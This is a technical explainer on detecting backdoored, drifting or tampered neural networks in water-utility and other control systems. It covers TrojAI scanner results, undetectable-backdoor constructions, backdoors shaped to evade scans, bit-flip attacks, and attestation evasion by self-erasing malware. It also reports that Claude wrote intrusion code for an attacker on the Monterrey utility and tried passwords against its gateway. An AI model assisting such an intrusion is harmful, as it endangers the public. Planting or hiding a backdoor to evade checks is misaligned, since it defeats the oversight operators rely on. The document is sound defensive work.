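# Detecting tampered, drifting or manipulated machine-learning components in cyber-physical systems

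## How learned components fail in physical systems, and why attack signatures miss it

A cyber-physical system is a set of computers, sensors and actuators that monitor and control a physical process, such as a town's water supply or the movement of trains through a junction. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control the physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts industrial control systems, building automation, transportation systems and physical access control systems as OT. A fault in OT has physical effects, such as a valve opening or a pump stopping.

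Engineers write much of the logic in cyber-physical systems by hand, but some parts, called learned components, now get their behaviour from training on data. One example is a neural network that reads a camera image. A learned component relies on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Each run of the trained model on one input is an inference. Many learned components run on edge devices, which are small computers near the sensor or machine. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer trains the model elsewhere, possibly on a large server, then compresses it and installs it on a device with little memory, computing power or energy. Local inference gives faster answers and keeps the data on site, but it can leave the model in a cabinet that nobody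 visits for weeks.

A learned component can fail without crashing or showing any other sign of trouble. A network with corrupted weights or a doctored input image keeps returning numbers in the usual format, often with high confidence. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), which presents a hardware design for monitoring a model as it runs, starts from the premise that such failures produce no execution error, so a detector has to look for other evidence.

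### Where the models sit in a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from the sensors at the bottom to the business network at the top. The table below condenses the one in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance written by nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

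| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that trains the models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems (SCADA), operator displays | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
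| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and office data |

A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps and valves. The agencies say the table includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how many plants have a model at each level. They place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Their guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and they say owners may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation.

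The same document has a table of ten risks, which the agencies call incomplete. Some are management problems, including regulatory compliance, interoperability and the loss of manual skills when operators rely on the software. Others concern the output itself, including poor training data, drift, unreliable answers, and manipulation of data, models or deployment software. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The table also includes false alarms because they distract operators and can shut a plant down unnecessarily.

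That table puts every kind of manipulation in one row, under cybersecurity. This is enough detail for a manager deciding whether to buy a system, but too coarse for someone who has to detect the manipulation, because a check that catches an altered model file will not catch an altered image.

### A water utility with 200 stations

A hypothetical water utility has 200 stations, each with a tank, a pump that fills it, and a camera facing a gauge board on the tank wall. Once a second, a neural network on an edge device converts the camera image to a water level in metres and sends it to the PLC, which starts the pump when the level falls below 1.5 metres and stops it at 3.5. The camera is at level 0 of the Purdue model, and the edge device and PLC are at level 1. Apart from the camera, this setup is ordinary practice. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*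 describes PLCs that read tank levels and run pumps at remote sites, for utilities whose small staffs cannot travel to each one.

Suppose the tank holds 1.2 metres of water and the network reports 2.8. The number is in range, on time and in the right units. The PLC leaves the pump off and the tank drains. If pressure in the pipes then drops, untreated ground water could seep in, a danger described in the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). In CISA's terms, this network is an active system because its output directly influences control. The agencies urge caution with such systems because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

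Four different causes could have produced the 2.8.

The model may have been compromised before it was installed. Someone with access to the training data or the supplier's computers can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, such as an orange float on the water. The file installed at the station matches the supplier's bit for bit, the device has no faults, and the readings are correct on every day without a float. The backdoor is permanent, but it causes wrong readings only while the trigger is in view, which may be a week or a single second. Comparing the model's behaviour with a baseline, a record of its normal behaviour, helps little because the utility recorded the baseline from the compromised model.

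Tampering after installation leaves an earlier, untampered state to compare against. An intruder might swap the model file, edit the setting that converts pixels into metres, or corrupt the weights in memory, while the camera, images and message format all stay normal. Sateesan and Dushku point out that a few flipped bits can severely degrade a network, and that flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point weight can make an ordinary value enormous. The anomaly persists because the network uses the corrupted weight at every inference until someone restores or reloads the model. Even so, an image that barely involves the damaged weight may still give the right level. Failing hardware can cause the same corruption without an attacker.

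Drift can also occur without an intruder. Algae grows up the gauge board, the lens clouds over, or a contractor fits a lamp of a different colour. The model file and software are exactly as the utility installed them, and only the relation between image and water level has changed. CISA and its partners attribute drift to data that the original training set did not represent, and note that changes to a production process can cause it. Drift is persistent and usually gradual, though the new lamp would change all the images at once.

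Input manipulation also leaves the model and the device untouched. Someone alters what reaches them, for example by taping a printed strip over the gauge board or inserting a false frame between the camera and the edge device. The strip misleads the network until somebody removes it, while a single false frame affects one inference and leaves no trace in the model or the camera.

The longer an anomaly lasts, the more evidence a detector gets. A detector has only one chance to catch a transient anomaly, in the affected inference itself, but many chances to catch a persistent one, so Sateesan and Dushku let their monitor add up its verdicts over successive inferences. At one reading a second, a fault that lasts ten minutes gives 600 chances to notice it. The water utility can wait for more readings because a large tank drains slowly and one wrong second does little harm, but a braking system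 that acts on each image cannot wait.

### Signatures, specifications and baselines

Signature detection compares activity on a network or device with traces of known attacks. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US government bodies, lists typical traces: 21 internet addresses, each with the months in which the attackers used it. Operators can easily search their logs for these addresses, and a match is a strong lead. But the attackers used some of the addresses for only one month, and all 21 came from intrusions that investigators had already studied.

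A reading of 2.8 metres contains no such trace, because the same value has appeared in the same kind of message from the same device on thousands of days when nothing was wrong. A signature might still catch the break-in an intruder used to deliver an altered model, if the intruder reused a known address or tool. Drift, or tape on a gauge board, involves no break-in for a signature to detect.

Specification-based detection checks a system against rules that engineers write for its permitted behaviour. For example, the level must stay between 0 and 4 metres, it cannot fall faster than the outlet can drain the tank, and only one workstation may send new settings. A new attack still triggers the detector if it breaks a rule. The false 2.8 breaks none of these rules as long as the network's output reaches it slowly enough.

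Anomaly detection learns the baseline from data and flags departures from it. The monitor that Sateesan and Dushku built records eight quantities at each inference, including the average brightness of the input, the largest activation in one inner layer and the network's confidence. It flags the inference if any of the eight leaves the range seen in clean operation. Anomaly detection requires no knowledge of the attack, but it shows only that something is unusual, not what caused it. It also misses anything that does not change the quantities it measures. In Sateesan and Dushku's tests, the monitor reliably detected harmful weight corruption over consecutive inferences, but it missed most unfamiliar and manipulated images when they held false positives to 1%.

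*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey, presents learned anomaly detection as an essential answer to the limits of signatures and rules. This is fair but incomplete, because the detector is also a learned component. Its weights can change, its operating conditions can drift, and an attacker can craft inputs to evade it.

### Counting flags and alarms

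A flag is one detector's verdict on one observation. An alarm is a notice that goes to a person or a safety controller, and it may rest on many flags: a station could wait for five flags within ten seconds before it alerts anyone. Most detectors calculate a score for each observation and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that the utility tries a detector on 10,000 readings whose true levels it knows, with these invented results:

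| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct readings | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong readings that the detector flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct readings that it flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. A lower threshold might raise the detection rate to 97% and the false-positive rate to 5%. Because the two rates move together, a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, more than half of the 189 flags in the table fall on correct readings, because correct readings are so much more common than wrong ones.

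### What the public record shows

Attacks on conventional control systems are well documented. In a campaign that began in November 2023, a group with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices of a make used in water systems and other critical infrastructure, and replaced valid control logic with malicious code. According to the FBI, Iranian-affiliated attackers have disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in several US sectors since at least March 2026. At one site, they loaded a project file (a PLC's program and settings) that kept the existing logic for downstream functions but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The FBI and CISA also found falsified operator displays, and changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without operators being alerted.

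The attacks on water utilities in July 2026 were cruder. The attackers reached PLCs over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, which locked the operators out. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, some involving loss of pressure or flooding. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, and said that over 100 US water systems were targeted that month (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). In November, US agencies warned that an intruder who attacked refrigeration controls could force equipment into continuous heating and hide the true temperature from staff (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*).

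In one reported case, the attacker used AI but did not target a learned component. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attacker had the language model Claude write the intrusion software. Claude also identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target and tried lists of common passwords against it, without success. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

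Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on the models themselves, but in the laboratory. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works on models that run on edge and mobile devices. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial inputs, a kind of manipulated input, and the reviewers found no matching defence paper in their set. Half of the defence papers addressed theft of the model, which is more a commercial concern than a physical one. There is much more research on adversarial inputs outside this niche, so the gap is in defences suited to small devices. Laboratory studies also give attackers favourable conditions. Sateesan and Dushku, for instance, assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and all its weights, and they tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with no physical plant attached.

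A limited search found no publicly confirmed case of a tampered learned component in infrastructure. Attackers may not have needed to tamper with one, since changing a password was enough to put utilities on manual operation. Such tampering may also be hard to recognise. One organisation caught its July intrusion when it noticed discrepancies in the control logic of several sites. An engineer can read control logic line by line, but nobody can read a network's weights that way, and a utility with no second measurement of its tank might well blame an empty tank on a faulty pump. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that tampering is rare, though it is a decent reason to take exposed PLCs off the internet first.

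## Checking a model before it is installed

Because a network's weights are unreadable, a buyer has to judge a model by its origin and behavior. The best time to do this is before installation, when no equipment depends on the model and a large computer can run the checks. The smallest devices may be unable to run heavy checks later. One survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed found that microcontrollers lack the computing power even for TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic.

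Suppose the water utility is buying its gauge reader from an outside supplier. The utility makes an inventory, verifies the supplier's signature and records, screens the model for backdoors, and tests the exact version that will run at the stations. It records a baseline last, so that the baseline describes a model that has passed the other checks.

### The inventory

CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to list every AI component and everything that relies on one. For the gauge reader, the components are the model file, the setting that converts pixels into metres, the camera, and the software library that runs the network. The PLC, the pump, the operators' display and the archive of past levels all rely on them. If an analyst later trains a leak detector on that archive, it belongs on the list too, because any wrong levels in the archive will be in its training data.

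The list should also cover AI built into other products. Some OT devices now include it, so the agencies suggest contracts that require suppliers to describe the AI features and let the operator control when they are on.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the supplier calculates a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The utility recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. It should get that key by a separate route, since an intruder who can replace the file on a download page can probably also replace a key posted beside it.

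A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the model behaves well, because the supplier may have signed a file that already contained a backdoor, perhaps without knowing it. In data poisoning, an attacker slips doctored examples into the training data, and ordinary training then builds the backdoor into the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) cites attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.005% of the data poisoned.

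The supplier may also have built on a model that someone else had already tampered with. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, trains it a little further to add a backdoor, and uploads it again under a similar name. The early BadNets experiments showed that a backdoor in an image classifier can survive retraining for a new task.

Owners therefore need a record of what went into the model. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. CISA advises owners to require one from OT suppliers, along with details of the model's supply chain, such as where it is hosted. CISA applies the same minimum contents to AI as to other software, and refers readers to a G7 paper that discusses additions. For a learned component, the additions matter more than the libraries. A useful record lists the base model and its source, each set of training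 data, every later round of training, and the tool that compressed the result.

The utility can't verify most of this, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside data and models fully. But if a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the utility can use the record to find which stations are running a model trained on it. A description of the network's structure also helps an engineer find backdoors built into that structure, such as a malicious activation function. The engineer can compare the network with the published design and ask the supplier to justify any difference.

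### How backdoor screening works

A high accuracy score on ordinary images can't rule out a backdoor, so screening methods look for its side effects instead.

Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. In the usual version for images, the tester takes some clean images x and looks for a mask m, which says where the pattern goes, and a pattern p, such that the altered image

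x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

makes the network give a chosen wrong answer t. An optimiser adjusts m and p to minimise L(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|, where f is the network, L measures how far its answer is from t, and the last term penalises large masks. Almost any network will give the wrong answer if the pattern covers enough of the image. A real backdoor usually gives itself away because a small pattern is enough. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, runs the search for every class and compares the patterns it finds.

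The gauge reader outputs a level in metres, not a class. A tester could instead search for the smallest patch that makes it report more than 1.5 metres for images of a nearly empty tank, a reading that would keep the pump off. This adaptation is sensible, but there is little evidence on how well it works.

Running every search to the end is slow. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per object-detection model, while the contest allowed ten minutes. A scanner called ODSCAN cut the scan time to a few hundred seconds. It drops unpromising pairs of objects, returns a result early, and searches only for polygon-shaped patches, on the reasoning that an attacker can stick a patch on an object more easily than alter a whole scene. Searching only for patches suits a camera at a water station but would miss an attacker who changes the lighting. Trigger reconstruction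 in general works poorly on large or variable triggers, and a training technique called GRASP can shape a backdoor so that such searches miss it.

Weight analysis needs no images. The tester calculates statistics from each layer's weights, such as the mean, the extremes and the singular values (which describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions). The tester then uses these statistics to train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The statistics must not depend on the order of the neurons, because reordering a network's neurons can leave its behaviour unchanged.

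This approach needs a supply of similar models known to be clean or backdoored, and few utilities have one. It works better when the supplier started from a public base model, because the tester can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Reese and colleagues also found that it gets harder as models grow, and that a large network doing a simple job has plenty of spare capacity to hide a backdoor. Reading a gauge is a simple job, so the utility has a security reason to prefer the smallest network that does it well.

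Other detectors examine how the model reacts when the input changes. STRIP lays one image over another and measures how much the model's answer varies. The answer for an ordinary image shifts as the overlay hides its features, while an image containing the trigger tends to keep producing the attacker's answer. But STRIP classifies inputs rather than models, so it can reveal a backdoor in an acceptance test only if the test images happen to include the trigger. SRI, one of the research teams, measured how strongly a model's outputs depend on each part of a clean input, and trained a classifier on those sensitivities. In a simulated world with pools of lava, only the clean agent's sensitivities steered it away from the lava.

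| Method | Access to the model | Data | Computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights, to calculate gradients | Some clean inputs | Minutes to days per model | Large, variable or specially shaped triggers |
| Weight analysis | Weights | No inputs, but many reference models | Usually low once the classifier exists | Large networks, few reference models |
| Input sensitivity | Weights, to calculate gradients | Clean inputs and reference models | A gradient calculation for each input | Results depend on the task |
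| Overlaid inputs (STRIP) | Outputs only | Clean inputs to overlay | Several inferences per input | Needs a triggered input |

### What TrojAI tested and found

The largest public test of these methods is TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and grouped them into 27 datasets. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams received some of the models to develop their detectors. They then submitted their software to NIST, which ran it on models it had withheld, using machines with no internet connection. Nobody could inspect a suspicious model by hand, so the scores measure what an automatic tool can do.

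The main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table compares results that Reese and colleagues report for the same rounds. The middle column includes some methods, such as SRI's sensitivity test, that do not reconstruct a trigger.

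| Models under test | Trigger reconstruction and related methods | Weight analysis | Total time for weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 | 34 hours |
| Agents in a simulated lava world | 1.00 | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Android malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Botnet traffic detection | 0.71 | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

The botnet round most closely resembles network monitoring in a plant, and both approaches did poorly in it. The choice of tool also matters a good deal. In an image-classification round in February 2021, three teams using trigger reconstruction scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same task. Two teams achieved perfect scores on language models in 2024, but the test set contained only 12 models.

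Detectors did worse on models unlike those they were built for. The organisers took detectors from three successive image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One strong team's second-round detectors performed as well on the first round's models, but none did well on the third round's. Its third-round detectors worked to some extent on both earlier sets. Detectors thus handled older problems better than newer ones, whereas a buyer worried about the next attack needs them to handle newer ones. The rounds differed in more than their triggers, so this is only indirect evidence about unseen triggers. A separate analysis found many detectors robust to a change of network design but very sensitive to the trigger's characteristics and the training settings. One exception was SRI's sensitivity test, which scored 0.98 in a new version of the lava world without any retuning.

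TrojAI's backdoors were also unusually reliable, because a model had to respond to its trigger most of the time to enter the test set. An attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor if the trigger has many chances to work. An orange float used as a trigger gets 3,600 chances if it stays in view for an hour and the system takes one reading a second. When the organisers tried detectors on leftover models with weaker backdoors, the median drop in AUC was under 0.05 for models that answer questions about a text. For a dozen language models, however, results varied widely among detectors that had scored perfectly on the original test, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing.

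False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Some clean networks learn a shortcut from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and a small pattern can exploit it just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. Finding one is still useful to a water utility, because a network that can mistake an empty tank for a full one due to a patch of glare is unfit for the job, whether or not anyone planted the flaw.

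Other false positives are errors, and they matter more in practice than in the contest, where half the models had backdoors. Suppose a tool catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 on the market has a backdoor. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 100 clean ones and probably the backdoored one. A flag from such a tool should lead to a check with a second method and questions for the supplier. A clean result makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

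### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can build backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

One backdoor construction works with any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a hidden check that treats part of the input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the answer the attacker chose. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a valid signature, so a tester who only submits inputs and reads outputs can't feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. A tester who opens the model file could still find the signature check.

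A second construction escapes detection even by a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. In one version, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the next layer. A malicious trainer draws them from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Distinguishing these weights from honestly drawn ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is intractable. A similar construction for simple networks with random first layers relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem.

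These results rule out an efficient screening test that catches every backdoor. They don't show that every backdoor is hard to find, or that the second construction extends to the deep networks in ordinary use. Both constructions require the attacker to control the training process or the finished model. Someone who can only add doctored images to a dataset can't choose the network's random numbers, and screening remains useful against that attacker. Against a dishonest trainer, the utility gains more from controlling who trains the model and keeping an independent measurement of the tank than from screening.

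Another option is to assume the model has a backdoor and try to remove the backdoor. TrojAI scored such repairs by fidelity, which is the share of the backdoor's success removed multiplied by the share of normal accuracy kept. A repair that removes 80% of the backdoor's success and keeps 95% of the accuracy scores 0.76. The best method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, while the best listed result for language models was 0.52. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, so rejecting a suspect model is usually better when the component is as easy to replace as a gauge reader.

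### Testing the compressed version

To compress a model for an edge device, a supplier may store each weight as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal, or delete weights that seem to contribute little. This produces a different file that behaves slightly differently, and an attacker could in principle design a backdoor that works only after the weights are rounded. None of TrojAI's 27 datasets is devoted to models compressed for edge devices, so its scores may not apply to them.

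The utility should therefore ask for both the full-precision model and the compressed one. Gradient-based searches for triggers work most easily on the full-precision model, since rounding interferes with the gradients. The tester can then run any reconstructed trigger on the compressed model and compare the two models' readings on the same images. A difference of a centimetre can matter at 1.5 metres, where it decides whether the pump starts, but may not matter at 2.5 metres. If the supplier also provides the compression tool and its settings, the utility can repeat the conversion and check that it gets the same file.

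CISA recommends testing first on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic, non-production systems with hardware in the loop, meaning that real devices run against a simulated process. Here, the real edge device would read recorded images and send level readings to a real PLC, which would control a simulated tank. This can reveal problems that testing the model file on a laptop cannot, including slow responses, which the agencies warn may break OT's strict timing requirements.

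### The baseline record

Once the model has passed, the utility records how it behaves on trusted images from its own stations, for which someone has measured the water level by another method. The record identifies the model file by its hash and lists the device type, software versions and settings, since a change in any of them can change the results. CISA advises owners to maintain such a known good state so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup.

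The first part of the baseline is a set of reference outputs on a fixed collection of images. For each image, the record should give both the model's reading and the true level. If the model reads 2.31 metres when the true level is 2.30, a later reading of 2.30 for the same image is more accurate, but it still shows that something has changed. The utility should also record how much the readings vary when the same device repeats the test. It should keep some of the images off the device so that an intruder can't store the expected answers there.

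Activation ranges are the lowest and highest values that chosen layers produce on clean images. Setting them reliably takes many images. If n independent images set the range for one quantity, the chance that the next normal image falls outside it is about 2/(n + 1). With 500 images, the chance is 0.4%, which means about 345 false flags a day at one reading a second. With 100,000 images, there are fewer than two a day. A day of video contains 86,400 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it provides far fewer independent images. The utility should set the ranges on one group of images and count the false flags on another, taken on different days.

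The record includes the typical and slowest inference times, measured on the real device with its other software running, both just after start-up and once the device has warmed up. An average would not show the occasional slow inference, which might make the PLC act on an old reading.

The record must also state which operating conditions the data covered: the range of water levels, day and night, rain, the type of lamp and the camera's position. It should list the conditions that were missing, such as frost or algae on the gauge board. If an unusual activation then appears during frost, the operators can see that the model is running in untested conditions and that they don't yet have grounds to suspect tampering. If the utility changes the lamp, the camera or the model, it needs a new baseline and should keep the old one for comparison.

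## Verifying that the installed model has not been altered

The supplier's signature and the baseline describe the model on the day the utility accepted it. The station then runs for months, during which an intruder or a hardware fault can change the model. The utility has an exact copy of the approved model to compare with the installed one, and a single differing bit is evidence of a change. A trustworthy measurement of the installed model is harder to get, because an intruder who controls the edge device can also control what it reports.

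### Secure boot and the model hash

Secure boot checks the software each time a device starts. A small program in read-only memory verifies the signature on the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader then verifies the operating system, which can verify the application and the model in the same way. *Verified Execution*, part of the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system, describes such a chain, which is meant to let a computer recover by rebooting even after an intruder has gained full control. One survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed counts secure boot among the protections light enough for microcontrollers.

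Secure boot catches altered firmware, a replaced operating system and, if its chain of checks extends that far, a swapped model file. If the chain stops at the operating system, the device will still start when the model has been altered. Secure boot also misses changes made after start-up. An intruder who exploits a flaw in correctly signed software can alter the model in memory, and the next check comes only when the device restarts.

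To detect an altered model, the device can hash the model file at loading and compare the result with the hash in the baseline record. Nobody knows how to build a different file with the same hash under a modern 256-bit hash function, so a match is close to proof that the files are identical. The hash should also cover the setting that converts pixels into metres. An intruder who doubled that setting could make a level of 1.4 metres read as 2.8 without changing the network. The device should hash the copy in memory that it is about to use. If it hashed the file on disk and then read it again, an intruder could swap the file between the two reads.

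Hashing the model at load time misses later changes to the copy in memory. The program that calculates the hash must also be trustworthy, since a compromised operating system can run an altered model and report the hash of the original.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets the utility's server check a station without trusting the station's main software. It relies on a root of trust, a small part of the device that the other software can't alter. Only this part can use a secret key.

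The server sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The root of trust hashes the memory that holds the software and the model, then signs the hash together with the challenge. The server verifies the signature and compares the hash with the reference value for the approved model. Because the challenge is new each time, an intruder can't replay an earlier valid response.

Attestation detects a swapped model even if an intruder controls the operating system, as long as the root of trust is sound and the measured memory includes the model. If the device stores the model in flash memory but copies it into working memory to run it, a measurement of the flash doesn't cover the copy in use.

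Attestation also gives no information about the time between checks. An intruder could run an altered model overnight and restore the original before the morning check. This is known as the "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes malware that erases itself when its work is done, or as soon as it detects an attestation request, so checking at unpredictable times doesn't solve the problem.

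The paper's solution, RATA, adds a small piece of hardware that records when program memory last changed, and no software can edit this record. If the recorded time is later than the last authorised update, someone has changed the memory, even if they have since restored it. The check is also faster, because the device attests the recorded time and not the whole memory. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that checking 8 kilobytes of program memory on an 8 MHz microcontroller takes about 50 milliseconds with RATA and one second without it. *CASU* (2022) goes further and blocks every change to program memory while the device runs, except authorised updates. Both designs protect only program memory, so weights in working memory need a separate check.

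### Proving which model produced a reading

Attestation shows which model a device holds, but an intruder can leave that model in place and send the PLC a reading from another program. A proof of execution shows that the reading came from the model. The root of trust monitors a chosen function from start to finish, then signs the output together with the identity of the code, its inputs and the server's challenge. If anything tampers with the run or interrupts it, the device produces no proof. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues built an early version for very small microcontrollers, described in *APEX*.

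*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks on cheap edge devices. It uses TrustZone-M, a feature of some Arm processors that divides a chip into a Secure World for keys and other critical functions and a Normal World for everything else. Running the whole network in the Secure World would protect it, but the secure memory is often too small, and a bug in the inference program could then expose the keys.

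VECODI instead runs the network in a protected area of the Normal World's memory. To set it up, code in the Secure World hashes the inference program and the model, compares the result with the value stored when the provider installed them, and locks the memory. For each reading, the Secure World code checks a signed request, turns off interrupts so that no other software can run, and starts the inference program. The program reads the camera and immediately runs the network on the image. The Secure World code then locks the memory again and signs the result, which the server can verify without receiving the image.

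Kiri and colleagues built this on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q development board, which has a 110 MHz processor and 256 kilobytes of working memory, 64 of them secure. Their image classifier took up 76 kilobytes. An inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds with the protection and 1,160.93 without it, an overhead of 0.07%. That figure excludes the further 230 milliseconds needed to sign the proof, because the comparison system would also have to sign its output. The Secure World needed 1,523 lines of code, compared with 34,865 if it had contained the inference program.

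This board takes about 1.4 seconds to produce a signed reading, so it couldn't give the water utility one reading a second. It also can't respond to anything else during an inference. A large tank can tolerate both limits, but many real-time systems can't. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) addresses proofs for such systems. Kiri and colleagues suggest covering several readings with one proof, or replacing the public-key signature with a shared secret key. A shared key takes less computation, but anyone who can check a proof with it can also forge one.

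The team tried to read and overwrite the protected memory, replay an old request, exceed the permitted number of inferences and forge the model's identity. The board blocked every attempt. The team ran one test for each type of attack, so the tests show that the mechanisms work but are not a thorough search for weaknesses.

The security argument assumes that secure boot works, the Secure World code has no vulnerabilities, the model provider is honest and the inference program is correct. It excludes physical attacks, such as hardware modification and deliberately induced faults. The system can therefore produce a valid proof for a wrong level reading if someone tapes a strip over the gauge board or splices a device into the camera cable. A bit flip in the locked memory might also go unnoticed, because the design checks the model's hash at set-up and then relies on the lock.

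### How weights change in memory

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In a weight stored as an 8-bit integer, which has 256 possible values, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1 and flipping the highest bit changes it by 128. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that reduced a model to random guessing by flipping 13 of its 1.2 billion bits. Other attacks change the model's answers for chosen inputs and barely affect the rest, so a test on ordinary images may not reveal them.

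These attacks require a lot of access. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker runs a program on the same machine as the model and knows the network's structure, its weights and some of the training data. This is plausible on a server that many customers share. An edge device at a water station normally runs only the utility's software, so the attacker would have to break in first, and might then find it easier to replace the model file.

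Bits also flip without an attacker. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) lists reduced supply voltage, ageing and radiation among the causes. For a water utility, these faults are probably a better reason to check the weights in memory than a precise attack on individual bits.

Some suppliers compile a model into a standalone program, so an attacker can corrupt the program code as well as the weights. *BitShield* reports that defences built for models in ordinary machine-learning software can't protect these compiled models. An integrity check for a compiled model should therefore cover both the code and the weights.

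### Checks on the weights in memory

Error-correcting memory protects well against faults but poorly against intruders. It stores extra check bits with each piece of data. A common type adds 8 bits to every 64, and can correct one flipped bit or detect two. If three or more bits flip, it may miss the error or change the wrong bit. It also calculates new check bits whenever a program writes to memory, so it won't detect malicious software that overwrites a weight with a normal write.

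The device can recalculate a checksum or hash from the model's weights and compare it with a protected, stored reference. A cryptographic hash of the whole model detects any change that is present when the device reads the weights. Shorter checksums detect changes less reliably but are quick enough to check often. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) describes RADAR, which stores a checksum for each group of weights and checks it while the model runs. *Crossfire* (2025), a paper on protecting graph neural networks, describes a scheme with only 2 or 3 bits per group. If a change scrambled a 2-bit checksum at random, one altered group in four would still match.

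NeuroPots avoids checking every weight by planting decoys that attract attackers. Suppose a neuron has output o and passes it on through a weight w. The defender multiplies the output by a factor γ and divides the weight by γ, so the next layer receives the same value as before:

(w/γ) · (γo) = wo

With the decoy, changing the stored weight by Δw changes the next layer's input by γΔw·o instead of Δw·o. An attacker searching for the most damaging bits is therefore likely to choose decoys. The device checks only the decoy weights and restores any altered ones from a protected copy.

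In tests with six networks and seven kinds of attack, Liu and colleagues detected every attack. They restored the model to within three percentage points of its original accuracy in 75% to 90% of cases on average, depending on the attack. But an attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them. An additional defence raised the number of flips such an attacker needed from 14 to 243 in one small network, but it doesn't guarantee detection. Random faults can hit any weight, so if decoys make up 0.5% of the weights, a single random flip will miss them 99.5% of the time.

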